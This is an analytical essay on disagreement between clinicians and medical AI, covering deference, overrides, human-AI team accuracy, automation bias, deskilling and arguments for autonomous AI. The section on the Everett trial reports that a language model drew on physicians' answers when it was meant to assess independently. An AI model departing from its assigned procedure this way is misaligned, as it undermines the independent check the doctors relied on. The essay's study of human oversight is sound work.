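A clinician and a machine can disagree even when they accept the same facts. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An invented system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker prefers close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and fears bleeding. The evidence on treating such small clots is mixed. Pozzi and colleagues examine three standard responses to this kind of disagreement and find them all too blunt.

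Dr. Parker could defer to PE-TER. Some philosophers favour this when a system performs at least as well as experts, and the idea has spread beyond philosophy. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports on a medical journal article arguing that AI alone could give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Even if that is true of diagnosis, it doesn't settle this case, because both sides agree that the scan shows a clot. They differ over how much the risk of bleeding should count, and PE-TER's accuracy gives it no special authority over how much this patient should fear a bleed.

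The doctor could instead override the system's recommendation. The EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association all call for people to have this power. Pozzi and colleagues object that these provisions don't specify when overriding is justified, so a doctor may reject a good recommendation simply because she dislikes algorithms. They concede that well-documented medical examples are lacking, so they cite a rollercoaster crash that seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system.

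In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study of ear images, clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 cases. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, only 31.7% of their final diagnoses were correct. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the rejected cases, and the clinicians could not question the patients. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that overriding the AI is safer.

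The remaining standard response is a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that a second physician review any diagnosis on which the doctor and the AI disagree. This could take too long when a patient has a clot in the lung, and the second physician might recommend a third treatment. Jongsma and Sand questioned the rule in a reply that year because it requires justification only when the doctor and the AI disagree, although they can agree and both be wrong. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* advises doctors not to treat a language model's agreement as independent confirmation, since doctor and model may both be relying on the same incomplete data. A sepsis model that has learned to detect clinicians' suspicion would be especially poor confirmation of that suspicion.

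Pozzi and colleagues recommend first finding the source of the disagreement, which may be the evidence, the weight it deserves or the values at stake. Dr. Parker might then order more tests, or settle on a shorter course of blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues think that some disagreements are worth leaving open because they reveal real uncertainty. Starke and colleagues, whose editorial Jongsma co-wrote, also treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than error. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol, whereas *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* calls for a structured framework, with the clinician responsible for acting in the patient's interests.

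The case for some procedure is stronger, because a doctor alone at night needs to know what to do if she can't resolve the question in time. A compromise isn't automatically safer, since a short course still exposes the patient to bleeding and may protect less well against another clot. But the procedure could consist mostly of questions, chosen by looking at the treatment threshold. If the software puts Mr. Doyle's risk at 20% and the doctor puts it at 12%, both figures are above his 9% threshold, so he can get antibiotics even if they still disagree. If his threshold were 15%, the difference would affect the decision, and she should look for the fact or test that explains it. If they disagree about H instead, she should ask Mr. Doyle.

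*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients can't reasonably decide between a doctor and an algorithm when they aren't equipped to assess either. That warning is fair when the dispute is about probability, but Mr. Doyle is the best judge of how much he would mind another bowel infection. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should also tell patients that the AI disagreed. Disclosure could change care. In the online experiment reported in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, participants thought less of radiologists who recommended less testing than the AI's finding implied, but on average not of those who recommended more. A doctor who expects that reaction has a reason to order the extra test even when she thinks the patient would be better off without it.

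## Whether clinicians and machines do better together

When a doctor and a machine disagree, having both helps the patient only if the team usually settles on the right answer. Researchers use the term "complementarity" for a team doing better than either the human or the machine alone. This is a stricter test than whether software helps doctors, because a team can do better than the doctor but worse than the software alone.

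### When a team can beat its better member

Take a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot. In an invented example, a machine is right 90% of the time and a clinician 80%. Their errors are independent, so the clinician is no more likely to be wrong about the patients the machine gets wrong. Out of 100 patients, the expected results are:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
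|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Machine wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The clinician and the machine disagree about 26 of the 100 patients, and one of them must be right each time because there are only two possible answers. If the team keeps every answer they share, it gets 72 patients right from those answers alone. If it also picks the right answer in a share *q* of the disagreements, its accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26*q*. To beat the machine's accuracy of 0.90, *q* has to be above 18/26, or about 69%.

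A team that always accepts the machine's answer scores 90%. If it tosses a coin whenever the clinician and the machine disagree, it scores 85%, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the machine alone. If it always chose correctly between them, it would score 98%.

Counting overrides is another way to do the same calculation. Suppose the clinician overrules the machine on six of the eight patients it got wrong and on three of the 18 it got right. The team then scores 93%. To beat the machine, the team needs more good overrides than bad ones, and here the clinician has more than twice as many chances to make a bad one. As machines improve, the team must settle a larger share of disagreements correctly to beat them. With the clinician still at 80%, that share is 83% for a machine that is right 95% of the time and 92% for one that is right 98% of the time.

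It is optimistic to assume that the clinician and the machine make errors independently. If blurred scans mislead both, the clinician may be wrong about every patient the machine gets wrong. They would then disagree about only 10 patients, and the machine would be right about all 10, so no way of choosing between their answers could beat the machine alone. A good team therefore needs members who make different mistakes and a way to tell whose answer to trust. A nurse who knows something that isn't in the record can help with both.

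### The pattern in experiments up to 2023

The best-known summary of the evidence, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is now dated. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

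Results depended heavily on which member was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One research group ran the same experiment on different tasks and got both results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
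| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel task had a yes-or-no answer, so the arithmetic above applies. If errors were independent, participants settled about 60% of disagreements correctly but needed 69% to beat the AI.

That arithmetic is the same whichever member is more accurate, so it can't explain why teams gained in one case and lost in the other. The likely explanation is that in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but didn't test directly, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Researchers had hoped that explaining the AI's answer or displaying its confidence would help people choose, but neither made a significant difference on average.

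The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose from a fixed set of options and a small gain when they created something, such as a text or an image, although the gain could have been due to chance. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance, too few to say whether that works better.

Applying this to hospitals requires some caution, because the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. The comparison is also strict, since it measures each team against whichever member did better in that experiment, and luck slightly inflates the better score. Still, medicine doesn't look like an exception. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that at least 20 of the experiments were medical. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which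 teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

### Giving doctors a language model

The trial that brought this problem to many doctors' attention also tested a model that is now old. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The scores therefore measure reasoning rather than the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

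Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it, with a plausible range from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, points out that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

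It is unclear why the physicians gained so little from a tool that outscored them. Poor prompting is a plausible explanation, because the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while 29 of the 50 physicians used such models less than once a month or had never used one. The physicians may also have stuck to their first impressions, but the trial tested neither explanation. The trial's score for GPT-4 alone comes from only three runs through six cases.

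In a follow-up, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the earlier cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4, but changed how the physicians and the model worked together. In one group, physicians entered the case and saw the model's assessment before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, then pasted in the case and their answers. The model was supposed to assess the case independently, then write a synthesis that showed where the two assessments agreed and disagreed and criticised both.

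| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's assessment | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |

This is much better than giving doctors a chatbot with no set way to use it. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in 12. Some of that gain may come from looking at the case a second time, because the 75% baseline was these same physicians' first answers. The group that saw the AI's assessment first had made no earlier attempt, so its higher score is more persuasive evidence that the AI helped.

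Neither group beat the AI alone, and the differences in score were not statistically significant. But the researchers graded only 30 answers from the AI alone, too few to establish that the teams matched it. The transcripts also suggested that the model drew on physicians' answers when it was supposed to work independently. A model that does this will tend to repeat a doctor's mistake rather than give a different answer that might expose it.

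### Radiologists with AI

Radiologists have used AI for longer than most doctors, and experiments with them show more clearly what goes wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied the information that professional radiologists received. On average, the radiologists performed better when given contextual information about the patient, but not when given the AI's predictions.

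Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so they kept their own view too often when the two differed. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, so they counted a shadow twice when it had also influenced the prediction. The researchers conclude that, unless training or design can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give each case to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. A revised version from August 2026 keeps these findings.

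Sweden's MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. It randomised 105,934 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the AI scored scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

The final results, published in January 2026, compare rates of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). That is 12% lower with AI, or roughly 82 women instead of 93. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and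 it did. A gap of about 11 women could easily be due to chance, so the results don't support headlines saying that AI cuts these cancers.

Other results favoured the AI arrangement more clearly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the arrangement found 29% more cancers at screening and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that false positives were no more common. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The lower number of large and aggressive interval cancers suggests at least some of the extra detections mattered.

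The MASAI trial compared a radiologist and an AI with two radiologists. For a screening programme short of staff, that is more useful than a comparison with AI alone, and the trial is good evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most women. But it had no group whose scans the AI read alone, so it can't show whether a radiologist and an AI together do better than either would separately.

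Evidence from routine use is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing software to detect clots in the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while diagnostic speed and patient mortality didn't change.

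The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI flagged while others accepted nearly all of them, so the AI's effect on a patient's diagnosis could depend on which radiologist in the hospital system read the scan. The unchanged mortality is reassuring about the heavier workload, but it is a weak measure of reading accuracy because most people scanned for a suspected clot survive whatever the radiologist decides.

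### Newer models tested without a partner

Much of the recent excitement comes from studies that compare AI with doctors rather than test them as a team. In one, an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, called the model quite accurate but said the open question was "how the heck do you introduce it into clinical workflows" so that care improves.

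The most striking result so far comes from Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which runs several AI agents as a panel that proposes diagnoses, debates them and decides what to ask next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models (2025)*, an early report of the work, describes the test, which turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The physician or AI starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and reveals findings on request.

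The full study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. On these very hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them, according to Park's *Better than Doctors* (2026), a Korean account of the launch. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the doctors were not specialists working together, as they might be in a hospital on a case this difficult.

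The study compared MAI-DxO with physicians who worked without it, so it did not test a human-machine team. The only teamwork was among the AI's own agents. Physicians using the system might have scored higher or lower than 83%.

The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to improve on these systems. Diagnosis here is open-ended, so the clinician and the system can both be wrong in different ways, but the team still has to choose well when only one of them is right. The last column assumes that their errors are independent.

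| Test | AI alone | Physicians alone | Share of such cases the team must settle correctly to beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, emergency cases | 67% | 55% | 62% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 82% |
| MAI-DxO, very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 90% |

A generalist would find it hard to recognise the right answer nine times in ten on cases she would usually get wrong by herself. She might manage it, because judging a proposed diagnosis can be easier than thinking of it, and discussion might lead to an answer that neither she nor the machine had at first. But if she simply backed her own judgment, the results would be much worse.

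### The case against keeping a human in the loop

In their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skill. Once AI is consistently better than doctors, they argue, a human who steps in to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They think AI could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

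Their evidence that human checking does harm includes the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and research showing that people, especially highly trained experts, are reluctant to follow algorithms. They also cite chess, where a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone for some years after computers overtook the best players. By 2017 the computer no longer gained from human help.

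Two of the four authors have a financial stake in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to check their evidence, and most of it holds up, within limits. The meta-analysis does show that when an AI outperforms people, teams of people and AI do worse than the AI alone.

The meta-analysis doesn't show that adding AI to a doctor's work makes care worse than it is now. When the AI was the better member, teams still beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations, a larger gain than when people were better. A hospital that can only choose between doctors with AI and doctors without it should therefore choose doctors with AI. The human check worsens results only compared with letting the machine decide alone, which few hospitals can legally do.

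The finding also comes mostly from one arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then makes the final decision. In the Everett trial, changing the order and format of the exchange brought results much closer to the AI's score. Experts can also become more willing to accept good advice, as the radiologists looking for lung clots did when their rejections fell sharply. A doctor with an unrestricted veto will probably often lower the accuracy of a superior machine, but other forms of human involvement may not. Chess is a poor guide to this question because both players can see the whole board.

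### What case tests leave out

Doctors' organisations have answered the essay mainly by defending a wider idea of medicine. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine, and asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. In a survey reported by EMARKETER, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Neither reply addresses the claim about accuracy, and a patient with chest pain might well accept the language model if it were more likely than a doctor to be right.

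A better objection is that the tests rely on information clinicians have already gathered. Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information in every case. If Mr. Doyle became a written case, somebody would first have to decide that his lapsed pain relief was worth mentioning. The MAI-DxO test is more demanding because the AI has to request information, but when it requests an abdominal finding, the Gatekeeper can supply one that a doctor has already obtained by hand. On a ward, the examination may not have happened, the patient may be too confused to answer and the laboratory may have lost the sample.

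AI gathers information better than this objection might suggest. The essay cites a study of 159 simulated consultations in which physicians rated how well Google's AMIE system and doctors drew out patients' complaints. The ratings were favourable 97% of the time for AMIE and 50% for doctors. Actors describing a scripted illness are easier to interview than frightened people in pain, but the study at least tested AMIE in conversation rather than on a finished summary.

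Written cases also end at the diagnosis. A doctor treating Mr. Doyle can start an antibiotic, see how he is in the morning and change her mind, so a fair comparison would include his eventual outcome. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* makes this point from the history of quality improvement, where hospitals often got better at measured tasks without their patients doing any better. It cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which a language model that advised clinicians improved their documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

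The Kenyan result shows the risk of judging AI by paperwork, but it isn't evidence that clinicians do better than machines. The trial tested clinicians with AI support, so Emanuel and his co-authors could read it as another failure of clinicians and AI working together. They can also cite a 2023 trial with real patients, in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. Some of that difference may come from adjusting the dose more often, which a clinic could also do if it had the staff.

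Accuracy tests can miss benefits of teamwork too. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to experiments that ask only whether a clinician accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Wrong advice may still prompt a useful test or an earlier follow-up. If a false sepsis alert brought the nurse to Mr. Doyle's bed, where she learned that his pain relief had run out, an accuracy test would record an error even though the visit helped him.

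These objections make a strong case for keeping people involved, but a weaker one for giving them the final decision. Somebody has to feel Mr. Doyle's belly and notice that he is in pain, but that person could pass the findings to a machine that makes the diagnosis. This would still be a human-machine team, with the machine in charge. On accuracy alone, a doctor should be able to overrule the machine only if her good overrides would outnumber her bad ones when both had all the information.

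To find out whether clinicians and AI do better together, researchers would need to compare clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together on real patients, and follow them long enough to see how they fared. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Testing AI alone is harder, because current liability, regulatory and payment rules are written for care that a clinician supervises.

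## Why clinicians miss machine errors

Rules that require a clinician to supervise a machine assume that she will catch its mistakes without adding too many of her own.

### When checking helps

In a hypothetical example, a machine produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. A clinician reviews them all and wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 19 errors. If all errors count equally and she corrects every one she catches, her review lowers the total only if she catches more than 19 of the machine's 50 errors (38%). If she catches 60%, she removes 30 errors and adds 19, so the total falls from 50 to 39. If she catches 20%, the total rises to 59.

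To correct as many outputs as she spoils, a clinician has to catch a share of the machine's errors equal to *f* × (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the machine's error rate and *f* is the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. For a given *f*, the share she has to catch rises steeply as the machine improves.

| Machine errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors she adds by overriding 2% of correct outputs | Share of machine errors she must catch |
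|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 20 | 19.6 | 98% |
| 10 | 19.8 | More than 100% |

In the last row, she would make matters worse even if she caught every error the machine made.

Few hospitals would treat all errors as equally serious. Suppose the machine's errors are missed cases of sepsis, the clinician's wrong overrides lead only to unnecessary blood tests, and a missed case does ten times as much harm as a wrong override. The clinician then needs to catch only 3.8% of the machine's errors. If her wrong overrides withhold antibiotics from people who need them, she needs to catch far more.

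Real reviewers may also override far more than 2% of correct outputs. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which 19 surgeons saw AI overlays suggesting where to cut. They rejected 39.4% of the wrong overlays, just above the 38% in the example, but they also rejected 23.1% of the correct ones. At that rate, the clinician in the example would add about 219 errors. That figure is probably too high, because the published percentages imply that about three in ten overlays were wrong, which would make surgeons more suspicious of the rest. A surgeon who rejects a good suggestion may also make an equally good cut elsewhere. Still, a hospital that measures only how many errors its reviewers catch could miss most of the harm the reviewers cause.

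### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led to a different answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the machine didn't prompt her. It would be an error of omission if Mr. Doyle's belly became hard and his nurse waited for an alert that never came. Requiring her to approve every output would not prevent this, because there would be no output to approve.

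In 2023, before most current systems existed, Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known medical experiment on commission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

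| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The figures don't apply directly to clinics, because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. Correct suggestions also presumably raised the scores in the middle column, so the gap between the columns overstates how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

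### Doctors given faulty advice from language models

Later experiments tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians were offered the model's own recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

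Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a research talk, wrongly describes the 14 points as a drop relative to unassisted physicians. The comparison group also had ChatGPT, so the trial measured the difference between good and bad advice. It can't show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than they would have with no advice.

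Clinicians can still miss an AI system's errors when it shows its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions, first alone and then after they saw an AI system's answer and the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

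A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without supporting the answer, and many readers evidently missed this. The numbers are small, though, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have already been persuaded by it and read the passages generously.

Less experienced clinicians may catch few errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, an older model. They did no better when the stakes were higher. At that detection rate, the clinician in the example would raise the total number of errors from 50 to about 61.

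In clinical practice, doctors catch some kinds of error much better than others. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department where doctors edited summaries drafted by a language model. They removed 18 of 22 statements unsupported by the record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly. A doctor who has just seen the child may notice an invented symptom at once, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look like ordinary medical prose. None of the errors left in the final records was serious. But the trial had only 58 AI-drafted records, so it could plausibly have found no serious errors even if 5% of such records contained one.

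Some evidence also suggests that doctors don't simply copy what a model gives them. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, an analysis could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This finding doesn't show whether the doctors would have spotted a wrong answer.

### Rare errors and little time

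A reviewer who almost never finds an error tends to stop looking closely. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls this "vigilance decrement". Suppose a nurse checks 20 outputs per shift. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, she can expect one error per shift, but if it is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, she can expect one every 50 shifts, and by then she may be approving outputs without checking them. She may also never learn that she missed the error. The legal scholar Price notes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed and that many kinds fall outside regular reporting.

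Doctors miss common machine errors as well as rare ones, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers cut the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% reported it when asked directly. These figures are from Neely (2026), *A human in the loop is not a control*.

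Even at the start, when the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer. By the final stage every answer was wrong, and they rejected little more than half. The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Its AI also failed far more abruptly than most real systems would, and a gradual decline might be even harder to notice.

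Time pressure makes all of this worse. AHRQ links automation bias to heavy workloads, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check. Checking a language model's advice properly can be very hard, and it involves much of the work the model was supposed to save. Ashoo divides this check into confirming that the sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, judging whether the model interpreted them correctly, and deciding whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient.

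Even at one minute each, reviewing 1,000 outputs takes nearly 17 hours. The clinician who catches 60% of the errors in the example reduces the total by 11, so she spends about an hour and a half per error avoided. That time is well spent if the error would have killed someone, but not if it is a misspelled drug name that a pharmacist would query anyway.

### Watching instead of doing

Clinicians build much of their situational awareness, their grasp of what is happening to a patient and what comes next, by doing the work themselves. A nurse who takes a patient's pulse by hand also feels that his skin is clammy. If a sensor takes the pulse, she has to check his skin separately.

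Pilots ran into this problem decades ago. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by eye doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, describes the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots relied on an automatic system to control the aircraft's speed and did not realise they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air, and the crash killed some passengers and injured many more. The instruments showed the speed throughout, but the pilots stopped monitoring it after handing control of it to the automatic system.

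Airlines counter this partly by giving pilots the regular task of measuring and recording altitude, fuel and time to destination, and comparing them with the flight plan. A ward could similarly ask Mr. Doyle's nurse to write down how she expects him to be in two hours, then check whether she was right. This would take time she may not have, but it would make her think about the patient as well as the alert.

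### Losing the skill to check

A clinician who no longer practises a task may lose the ability to tell when the machine does it badly. The most widely cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after endoscopists had become used to working with AI, the share of unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Ong and colleagues consider a drop of that size clinically significant because missed adenomas raise the risk of later cancer.

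Like the TREWS study, this one was observational, so it can't show that the AI caused the fall. It compared unaided examinations before and after the AI arrived, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. If the endoscopists were busier in the later period, tiredness could also explain part of the drop. A stronger design would have tracked, over the same months, similar clinics that never adopted the AI, or randomly assigned endoscopists to use it or not.

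The result could also reflect lost effort rather than lost skill. An endoscopist who is used to a computer highlighting suspicious tissue may search less carefully when it is off. If so, a few weeks of unaided work might restore her performance, whereas lost skill could take longer to rebuild. The result is worrying enough to justify a better study, but it is weak evidence that AI is already making doctors permanently worse.

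Trainees face a different risk, which Ong and colleagues call "never skilling". An experienced endoscopist can relearn what she once knew, but a trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier standard to return to. Ong and colleagues suggest restricting access to AI tools in clinical care until trainees have basic competence.

### What medicine can borrow from aviation

Aviation's main lesson is that skill decays predictably but can be maintained. Airlines encourage pilots to fly manually when the workload is low or the weather is good. The European Union requires 48 hours in a simulator every three years. When pilots stop understanding what the automation is doing, their rule is to reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand the situation again.

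Ong and colleagues want medicine to adopt versions of these practices. Clinicians would handle a minimum number of cases without AI, and their results would serve as a baseline for detecting a decline. Simulations would include AI failures, and hospitals would sometimes switch off a routine system without warning to see whether staff could manage without it. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme already tests its human graders regularly, but most doctors never face such a test after their specialist exams.

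Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with aviation has limits. Patients are not standardised as aircraft are, and unlike passengers, they have a say in what happens. Aviation has well-funded central bodies to enforce its rules, while healthcare is more fragmented. Aviation's automatic systems also have stated limits, such as the strongest crosswind in which a pilot may use automatic landing, but language models have no equivalent.

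Mistakes also usually come to light sooner in aviation than in medicine. A crew that flies too slowly finds out within minutes, and investigators can recover the flight data. If a doctor and an AI both miss an adenoma, the patient may not find out for years, if ever. Medicine can therefore copy aviation's training more easily than its practice of learning from every accident.

### The case against relying on clinicians

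Some critics have concluded that hospitals and regulators shouldn't treat a clinician's review as a safety measure. Toro-Tobon and colleagues, writing in *The BMJ* in May 2026, described a doctor who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may have unnecessary treatment. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision, and may be liable if the AI was right. Accepting is easier for her even when she has good reason to disagree. A doctor in this position could go along with the machine deliberately, whereas automation bias is usually described as a mental lapse.

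Abulibdeh and colleagues made a broader argument in *The Lancet* in June. According to a summary by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), they think oversight fails because AI can spread existing inequities on a huge scale, because a single reviewer can't see harms that fall on particular groups, and because clinicians lack the time to question what they are shown. The second problem is the hardest to fix with better training. Suppose a system is wrong for 5% of most patients but 10% of patients from one minority. A doctor who sees 20 patients from that minority can expect two errors instead of one, which is too small a difference to reveal a bias, though a hospital could detect it from thousands of records.

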